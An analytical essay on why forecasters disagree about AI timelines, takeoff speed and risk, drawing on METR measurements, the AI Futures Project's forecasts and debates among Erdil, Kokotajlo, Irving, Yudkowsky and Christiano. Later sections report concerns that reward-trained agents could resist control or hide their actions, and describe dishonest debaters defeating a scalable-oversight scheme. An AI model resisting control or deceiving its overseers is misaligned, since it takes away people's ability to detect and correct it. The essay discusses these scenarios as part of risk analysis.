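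### Disputes about the target

The formula gives the date when AI will reach a given horizon, but forecasters disagree about which horizon, if any, amounts to AGI. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do all eight-hour jobs. Its tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The times it records for people doing these tasks are also closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough to automate coding.

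Others think a fairly short time horizon might be enough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that people can rarely split a one-hour debugging job among several workers but can almost always split a project that takes years. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, AIs that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could carry out projects of any size, with some acting as managers. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. On METR's trend, AIs would reach 80-hour tasks by May 2027, but with only a 50% success rate.

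Another dispute is whether success on well-defined tasks carries over to ordinary work. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies have improved AI at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This is harder when success is vague or slow to appear, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

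*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. For matching models and 80% success, the task lengths estimated from METR's trend were 33 times those AI could handle inside OpenAI, and 41 times those at Google. But a factor of 33 is only five doublings, so if AI improves at real work as fast as on METR's tasks, it will reach any given level about 18 months later than the trend implies.

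A difference in growth rates would matter much more. Naam argues that the rates do differ, because OpenAI's internal figure rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This is a serious objection to the early dates, but it relies on a few months of data from one company. Naam also acknowledges the reply that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which would limit the measured success rate however good the AI became.

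### Disputes about the shape of the curve

METR uses an exponential because it fitted the results from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a particular date. METR also rejected a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because it saw no sign of slowing. However, the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, and METR notes that small differences in the data can imply very different ceilings. The results so far therefore cannot show whether or where the curve will level off.

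Forecasters therefore rely on arguments about causes. Some expect faster growth because they think AI will increasingly speed up its own development, while others expect slower growth because of limits on the current sources of progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year.

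The scale may also distort the shape of the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of task length is equally hard for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the past growth was easier than it looks on the chart. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling, which gives the extrapolation some support, at least up to the length of the longest tasks in the data. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI ability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, so a curve that bends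 upwards on one scale may be straight on another.

### One group's forecasts over a year

The AI Futures Project revises its dates every few months and explains why, so its forecasts show how much depends on these choices. Until August 2026, its main milestone was the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November, its main forecast was for the superhuman AI researcher, which must also be able to replace human researchers.

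| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | (starting point) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster METR trend and better coding agents |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

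According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland both shortened their estimates of the current doubling time in April, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings his date for an automated coder forward by about six months.

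In August the group added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers, so it does not need a target horizon. Kokotajlo's middle estimate was that AI made them twice as fast, an excess of 1 over their speed without AI. He expected this excess to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, an excess of 19. The same formula gives log₂(19) × 5, or about 21 months, which would be May 2028. He and his colleagues combined this with forecasts from METR's horizons and AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates.

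The August forecast also shows that people who share an office, a model and most of their evidence can disagree widely about capabilities. Brendan Halstead, who co-authored it with Kokotajlo and Lifland, had a median of January 2029, between their medians. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. All these dates assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, so expecting a pause does not explain the difference.

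Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report behind the November change, that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Either the model's capability forecasts were too confident or the new estimate is too high, and the evidence does not yet show which. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and the forecasters reached no firm conclusion about why their model's forecast had missed.

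Even after the METR report, forecasts of when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive depended on the method. The simple extrapolations, which leave out any further speed-up from automation, mostly gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The full model, restricted to runs that match the speed-up of 1.7, gave a median of February 2027. Mowshowitz read the same report and thought such an AI was slightly less likely than not to arrive in 2027. He also thought many of those who changed their dates that month should have done so earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their pace of development.

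Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is much later than any of these dates, partly because full automation is a more demanding milestone than a superhuman AI researcher. But if the trend in METR's November figures continued, AI's time horizon would double more than forty times by 2040, and AI could complete tasks equal to over twenty years of full-time work by everyone alive. The trend would pass any sensible target before then. For 2,000-hour tasks to remain out of reach until 2040, the doubling time would have to average about 25 months, seven times the present figure. Someone who gives 2040 without expecting a long pause must therefore disagree about capabilities, and think either that the trend will slow sharply or that success on software tasks is weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

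### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters' past accuracy could help decide between early and late dates. The longest record comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in 2025. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast and debated long-term risks in 2022, and the answers to 38 of its shorter-range questions were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

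Todd found the same error in forecasts made since early 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days, LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030. AI scored 94% in September 2026. Todd, who is also on the panel, had expected 32% by the end of 2026 and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He thinks he went wrong partly because he wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one.

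Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment in the wider economy yet. A forecaster can therefore expect test scores to rise far too slowly and still be right that the gains have had little effect elsewhere, which is part of what people with long timelines claim.

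At least until this autumn, the AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake and overestimated the pace of progress, though by less than most forecasters underestimated it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed. By August the group had raised the figure to between 70% and 90%.

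Revising a forecast quickly doesn't always make it more accurate. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, by March she expected more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her original forecast, though the comparison isn't exact because METR had moved to harder tasks by then.

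This record is evidence against people who predict late dates because they expect slow progress in coding and mathematics. It is much weaker evidence against someone like Erdil, who could accept every recent test score and still expect full automation to take until 2040. It also suggests that the amount of disagreement among forecasters is a poor guide to how uncertain they should be. The superforecasters and experts of 2022 erred in the same direction on AI, so the gap between their forecasts understated how wrong both groups could be.

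## Disagreement about takeoff speed

Two people who expect the same AI in the same year can still expect very different worlds five years later. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra writes that the dispute about AI risk is "secretly still mostly about timelines". She suspects that many people who aren't worried expect AGI early but think AI will transform the physical world very late or never. If she is right, people who agree about when AGI will arrive may still disagree about a later date that matters more. That would be a problem for the claim that disagreement about risk comes from alignment and control rather than capabilities.

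### Cotra's yardstick

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed in 2014 as the time from AGI to superintelligence. Cotra finds both terms too vague to measure the time between them, so she uses progress in physical technology, which people outside the AI companies could observe. She defines a "year of progress" as the average annual progress over the last 20 years or so in fields such as batteries, industrial chemistry and spacecraft. Her thought experiment assumes that AI takes over these fields' intellectual work in 2028, so everyone counts years of progress from the same start and can disagree only about what happens afterward.

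On the fast view, AI improves itself inside data centres, and progress in physical technology hardly speeds up until AI is vastly superhuman. Inventions like molecular nanotechnology and whole brain emulation then follow almost at once. On the slow view, progress in physical technology speeds up earlier and more gradually, and people see signs of this before AI can do all of scientists' work. Most sceptics, according to Cotra, expect no takeoff. They think AI will make research modestly faster, or will only maintain its old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated.

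These views lead to different answers to questions that seem to be about control. A country with a six-month lead in AI could impose its will on everyone else if AI advanced weapons technology by centuries in that time, but not if it advanced it by only seven months. Misaligned AI could drive humanity extinct if it could easily design a plague and then survive without people. Slowing down is also more valuable on the fast view, since a delay of a year or two might let people absorb the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200.

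Cotra suspects that other people hold these views, but she has no survey to support this. The LEAP panel fits only part of her description. Its experts expected AI's impact by 2040 to be about as large as electricity's, far short of a fast takeoff. But their median date for AGI is 2050, so they may expect modest effects by 2040 simply because they expect AGI to arrive later.

Matthew Barnett is a clearer example. In a conversation with Ege Erdil for Epoch AI, he gave a median of 10 to 15 years, or perhaps less, for AI capable of making the economy grow by 30% a year, and about 20 years or slightly more for the growth itself. He was only 70% or 80% sure that the capability would lead to the growth. That doubt makes his median for the growth later than his median for the capability, even if any growth would start as soon as the capability arrived. If the capability has a 75% chance of leading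 to growth, the chance that growth has started reaches 50% only when the chance that the capability has arrived reaches 67% (0.5 ÷ 0.75).

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against a sudden takeoff in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slow process by which organisations adopt those products and rearrange their work around them. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about four decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think the need for real-world experience limits how fast developers can improve some products.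 A company making self-driving cars, for example, has to collect experience on real roads and can safely expand only a little at a time.

Their view of risk depends on control as well as speed. They distinguish how capable a system is from how much power people give it, and expect familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and restricted access to keep even very capable systems under control. Their low estimate of the danger doesn't by itself show how much of it comes from expecting decades to adapt and how much from trusting these methods.

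The economy has so far behaved much as they would predict. Todd found that AI had greatly exceeded forecasts on tests and revenue by autumn 2026 without any large effect on output or employment. But their argument applies less well to AI research, so the case for a fast takeoff starts there. An AI company that automates its own researchers is both the developer and the customer, and most of the work happens on its own computers. It doesn't have to persuade a hospital to change its procedures or wait for a regulator to approve a product.

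### The feedback loop

A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software ever faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. A simple equation shows when this would happen. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a given number of chips, and let R be the effort going into research:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The growth rate is a percentage per year, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1 and raises it by about 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves.

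While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does the research, better software gives a company more or better AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

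| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 35 months |
| 0 | 1 | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 121 months |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold, which takes three years in the top row and ten in the bottom one. Small differences in λ and β, which nobody has measured well, can therefore produce very different takeoffs. In the top row, the doublings become so short that the equation gives infinitely good software after 46 months. That can't happen, so growth must stop at some limit that the equation leaves out.

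Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, state the same condition in terms of the returns to software research. The loop accelerates if the returns are greater than one, which in this equation means λ ÷ β is greater than one.

Researchers also disagree about how far the loop could run. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. One estimate comes from extrapolating a rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of data it learns from. Tillman doubts this estimate, which implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. If today's software is already close to the limit of efficiency, the loop may accelerate and still end before it changes much.

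### What could break the loop

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a company can't produce more chips by writing better software. Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so that R is the square root of their product. If AI multiplies the labour while the chips stay fixed, R rises only with the square root of A, and the loop accelerates only if half of λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, a forecaster who counts only labour gets a difference of 0.2, which is the top row of the table. One who thinks experiments matter equally gets 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2, which is the bottom row. Their estimates of how long a thousandfold improvement takes differ by a factor of more than three, solely because of what they assume about experiments.

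Better software can also reduce the compute that experiments need, which would partly restore the loop. Tillman and Davidson discuss the complication that some of the most valuable ideas help only at large scale. Their examples include the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each input. A million automated researchers, each with very little compute for experiments, might test such an idea, see no benefit and discard it.

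Training time could also be a bottleneck. If a new model takes three months to train, its makers can't produce a new generation every week, however quickly they have ideas. They could shorten the training runs, but they would then have to accept less training per model or find faster training methods.

Some parts of research may also take longer to automate than others. If AI makes nine-tenths of a ten-day project ten times as fast and can't help with the rest, the project takes 1.9 days, and even infinitely fast AI can't get it below one day. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, describes a similar bottleneck in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. He says a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times as productive, because its weaker judgement and limited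 ability to check its own work slow the rest of the work. New models fix some of these weaknesses, but Schulman thinks the cycle of excitement and disappointment could repeat more often than people expect.

Another question is whether AI that is good at AI research would become good at everything else. In the same discussion, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra imagines AI mastering whatever people turn into a test but still failing outside it, though he thinks this unlikely. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, considers a related objection from Cindy Wu, who says most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that AI can't cheat on. Patel replies that some measures of general progress already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also says a study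 he helped run found that, since 2019, better data has contributed more than better model designs to progress in the first stage of training. Most of the improvement in the data came from filtering it and generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. But the study used public datasets, so it is weaker evidence about the later stages of training, in which AI learns from attempts at particular kinds of work.

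### Erdil and Kokotajlo on a software explosion

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave a software-only explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years in the November 2026 conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo that Patel hosted. He described such an explosion as something like ten years of progress in six months, and said his belief about it was the main difference between him and both Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano.

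Erdil argues that the evidence so far can't justify much confidence in a feedback loop that runs through many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data, but he doesn't argue that an explosion is impossible. In terms of the equation, he isn't convinced that λ is larger than β once chips are scarce, or that it would stay larger for long enough.

Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. He thinks AI companies are close to automating the whole research process and will most likely do so in 2027, or otherwise perhaps in 2028 or 2029. He then expects progress to accelerate, more likely than not by a lot. As research sped up, he thinks, AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would "melt away", leaving systems that learn quickly from any kind of experience. Both main steps have to be quite likely for his total to exceed 50%,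 since 75% for each would give only 56%.

The two men agreed the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge, and that either figure was high enough for governments and companies to need a serious plan. Patel had introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying people would probably lose control to misaligned AI unless the companies slowed down substantially. His estimate of the danger therefore depends on the explosion as well as alignment. Erdil also thinks misalignment would slow AI's self-improvement, so even their dispute about self-improvement isn't purely about capabilities.

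### Evidence from inside the companies

METR's study of Anthropic is the most direct public evidence about the loop. METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks from August to October 2026, conducted about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

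The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for that lower result. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Lewis's objection that scales of AI ability lack a constant unit also applies to this index.

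METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. The cause matters because progress can accelerate without a feedback loop. Epoch AI compared straight-line and accelerating trends on four measures of capability by how well each trend predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new training method can raise the pace once without making each later improvement come faster than the last.

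Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must have become if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace:

1. Overall progress is the sum of growth in computing power and growth in software. If each used to contribute one unit a year, doubling the total from two to four with computing power still contributing one requires software to contribute three. Cotra estimates that software progress must be about two to three times as fast as before.
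2. Research depends on experiments as well as labour. If they matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. This brings Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, close to Cotra's estimate, although people may judge their own productivity badly. Cotra compares the speed-up to each researcher getting ten days of work done every day, which hiring ten times as many people would not achieve. If it keeps compounding, she says, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But on the same figures, AI had to make researchers about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress, so limits on experiments and harder ideas are already slowing the feedback loop considerably.

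Forecasters most need to know whether these limits will tighten. A single estimate of the current pace can't settle that, because a loop with λ slightly above β and one with λ slightly below it could both show a doubling this year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that conclusion. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate, but the recent internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

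OpenAI's evidence is mostly about activity. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that the company's AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its human researchers worked. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had many more chips. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

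OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, described the agents' performance as still uneven, as Schulman's argument would lead us to expect. But the September report found that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks of several levels of difficulty, so some of the bottlenecks may be easing.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion in October. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. On November 29, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might contribute a great deal while only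 keeping progress at its old rate, much as Cotra's sceptics expect.

LEAP's survey on AI research offers a wider range of opinion but little evidence about takeoff. The Forecasting Research Institute designed it to explore whether AI-driven research would lead to an explosion of capabilities, but none of the questions in its summary is directly about one. The survey ran in November and December 2025, before the evidence from 2026 was available. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The panel was too cautious, as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed by solving five of fifteen problems. The panel was also divided, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

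The panel's economic forecasts also suggest that few of its members had a fast takeoff in mind. The median expert expected leading AI companies' value per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030, an increase of about 40%. Companies whose AI had replaced most of their researchers would probably be worth more than that per employee. This is indirect evidence at best, because someone could expect a fast takeoff and also think that the stock market was in a bubble.

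### Whether takeoff counts as capabilities or control

Takeoff speed affects how able AI becomes and how long people have to respond, so it can appear on either side of the usual explanation. Suppose A and B both expect AI to automate all intellectual work in 2028. They also agree that people would lose control with a probability of 50% after a software explosion and 10% otherwise. A gives the explosion a 50% chance and B gives it 15%, so their risk estimates are:

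- A: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30
- B: 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.16

If researchers survey A and B only about when AI will arrive and how likely people are to lose control of it, the answers will match on the first question and differ by 14 percentage points on the second. The researchers will then attribute the whole disagreement to control. If they also ask about the explosion, they will attribute it all to takeoff, because A and B agree about everything else.

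A disagreement is better classified by the evidence that would resolve it. Measurements of λ, β and the importance of experiments would lead A and B to agree, while a better alignment method would lower both their estimates but would not change the reason they differ. Disagreement about how fast AI would improve if nobody intervened is therefore about capabilities. By this test, the main disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo is also about capabilities, even though much of its effect on risk comes through control.

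That effect can be large. Tillman and Davidson think a software explosion would be both faster and harder to govern than one that needed new factories. Christiano argues in Patel that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal the technology partway through an explosion, and the companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Outside checks may also come too late. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. A delay of nearly four months is tolerable if takeoff lasts a decade, but a fast takeoff could be mostly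 over by then.

Takeoff speed also depends on what people decide to do, and that part of the uncertainty does belong with control. But restrictions may slow AI less than they seem to. In August, OpenAI required researchers working on its Astra model to use more secure systems. The computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% the following week, but researchers moved most of it to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Forecasters who allow for intervention therefore have to estimate how much research would stop and how much would move elsewhere.

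The decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take to spread through the economy depend more on managers, regulators and builders than on what AI can do or whether it has the right aims. Speed also matters to people who expect alignment to succeed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject the common view that everything depends on alignment. They argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, leaving people to deal in quick succession with new weapons, attempts to seize power by whoever controls the AI, and decisions about the rights of digital minds. Two people equally sure that AI will do what its makers intend could still disagree sharply about the danger if one expects these problems to arrive over a century and the other within five years.

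## Disagreement about alignment and control

Forecasters who agree on when AI will surpass people and how fast it will improve afterwards could still give very different odds of disaster. Yudkowsky puts the risk close to 100%, while the AI researcher Quintin Pope told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he thinks alignment has been "basically solved". Part of their disagreement arises because people use the phrase "alignment difficulty" for several questions at once.

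### Four questions under one name

- **Aims:** does training give a system the aims its makers intend?
- **Persistence:** do those aims hold as the system becomes more capable and meets situations unlike its training?
- **Detection:** if the aims are wrong, will people notice?
- **Correction:** once people have noticed, can they stop the system or put it right?

Aims and persistence belong to alignment, while detection and correction belong to control. If *a*, *h*, *n* and *c* are the probabilities of a yes to each question in turn, the chance of losing control is roughly:

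(1 − a × h) × (1 − n × c)

The left bracket is the chance that the aims go wrong, and the right bracket is the chance that nobody then fixes them. The table applies this to three invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | Aims | Persistence | Detection | Correction | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 48% |
| Y | 80% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 11% |
| Z | 80% | 95% | 50% | 40% | 19% |

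All three are equally confident that training works on current systems. X and Y also agree that alignment is likely to break down later, but Y's risk estimate is about a quarter of X's because Y trusts people to catch the failure. X and Z have equally little confidence in control and disagree only about whether alignment will last. Someone who heard only the total risk estimates couldn't tell these disagreements apart.

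The formula leaves out an important link between persistence and detection. A more capable system with the wrong aims would also be better at hiding them, so anyone who doubts persistence has a reason to doubt detection too.

Real forecasters differ in the same ways. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument resembled Y, because they thought alignment was harder than he did but still expected people to contain the failures. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic separates whether today's models have good aims from whether good aims will persist in future ones. Posting as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He thought it would be a close choice between what an older Claude model would want on full reflection and what a typical person would want, and that he'd probably choose Claude. But he was very worried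 about future systems. An optimist could accept his view of today's models and reject only his forecast.

Opinions on control differ at least as much. Field's survey found that experts tend to see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Others, such as Nielsen (2025) in *ASI existential risk*, think the argument about control is beside the point because the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give to whoever uses it, including the power to make dangerous technologies more easily. Nielsen thinks many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. A low p(doom) may therefore reflect either confidence about control or a failure to consider other dangers.

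### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. gustaf (2026) published the text in *Transcript*. The two men began by taking turns to state beliefs, while the listener raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky first said he expected that current human institutions, or anything much like them, could not align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

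Yudkowsky gives his reasons in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement he wrote with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that AI won't stop at human ability, that superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, and that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They are much vaguer about timing. They wouldn't rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be only "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away.

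In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published by TIME in October, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He said he wasn't claiming precision, and meant that several basic disputes about AI remain open and probably won't be settled until it is too late to change course. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that developers have trained and tested every system so far in conditions where people, perhaps with help from other AIs, can still judge the work. People can't do this once systems exceed human ability, and Irving expects something like a phase shift at that point. Good behaviour might or might not continue past it, and there is no data yet from systems that have passed it.

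The companies hope to bridge the gap with scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise AI that they couldn't check alone. One version has two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, on the theory that the honest side will usually win. Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired when he was at OpenAI, tested the idea with human debaters arguing about physics problems. The dishonest debaters found they could win by giving an argument so long and complicated that neither debater could find the flaw in it. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the judge had no reason to believe it. Barnes had fixed earlier loopholes but couldn't fix this one. Irving says nobody has a good solution, and that other forms of scalable oversight could run into the same problem.

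He still thinks the companies' mixture of character training, oversight and monitoring could work, but he lacks a strong argument that it will. Resolution plans to look for one by combining small experiments with mathematical models of systems that don't exist yet. He regards alignment as an unsolved research problem, whereas Yudkowsky thinks today's institutions can't solve it.

Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years, which is at the early end of the range in *The Problem*. Early dates normally make forecasters more worried, yet his estimate of the risk is about half of Yudkowsky's, so their dates can't account for the difference. The claim that people differ about risk because they differ about alignment fits this pair well. The disagreement makes little difference to what they want done, since Irving favours slowing down now and Yudkowsky's institute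 wants governments to step in forcefully.

### Christiano's autumn estimates

Christiano's published figures show how one person's risk estimate can rise while his opinion of alignment stays much the same. In September 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In November he told Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%. The increase may be smaller than it looks, because 4% is already proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%.

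Christiano expects misalignment partly because companies train AI agents by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks. An agent trained this way could learn to want things that go along with reward, and to gain resources, resist control or hide what it has done in order to get them. He says public evidence from recent incidents suggests that this is more than a theoretical possibility. A software intelligence explosion would make the technical problem harder and failure more harmful. He also doubts that the companies' risk assessments are good enough to show when things are going wrong.

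Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is very close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016. In September Christiano cited both the recent trajectory of capabilities and the "continued difficulty" of alignment. By November he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slowed down. So the growth in his short-term worry seems to come mostly from capabilities, though he hasn't published a breakdown that would confirm it.

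Multiplying the one-third chance of superintelligence by his 50% chance of disaster if developers press on gives about 17%. That fits his remark to Patel that the risk would be well above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them much, though the match is only approximate because he didn't tie the 50% to a single year. The result would double if he either became sure that alignment would fail or thought superintelligence twice as likely.

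Christiano doubts that any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control, but this doesn't settle the odds that at least one will work. Suppose there are three approaches, each with a 40% chance of working. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If they would all fail for the same reason, such as people's inability to judge superhuman work, the chance is 40%. Two forecasters who agree on the odds for each approach can therefore disagree widely about the overall odds because they disagree about how closely the failures are linked.

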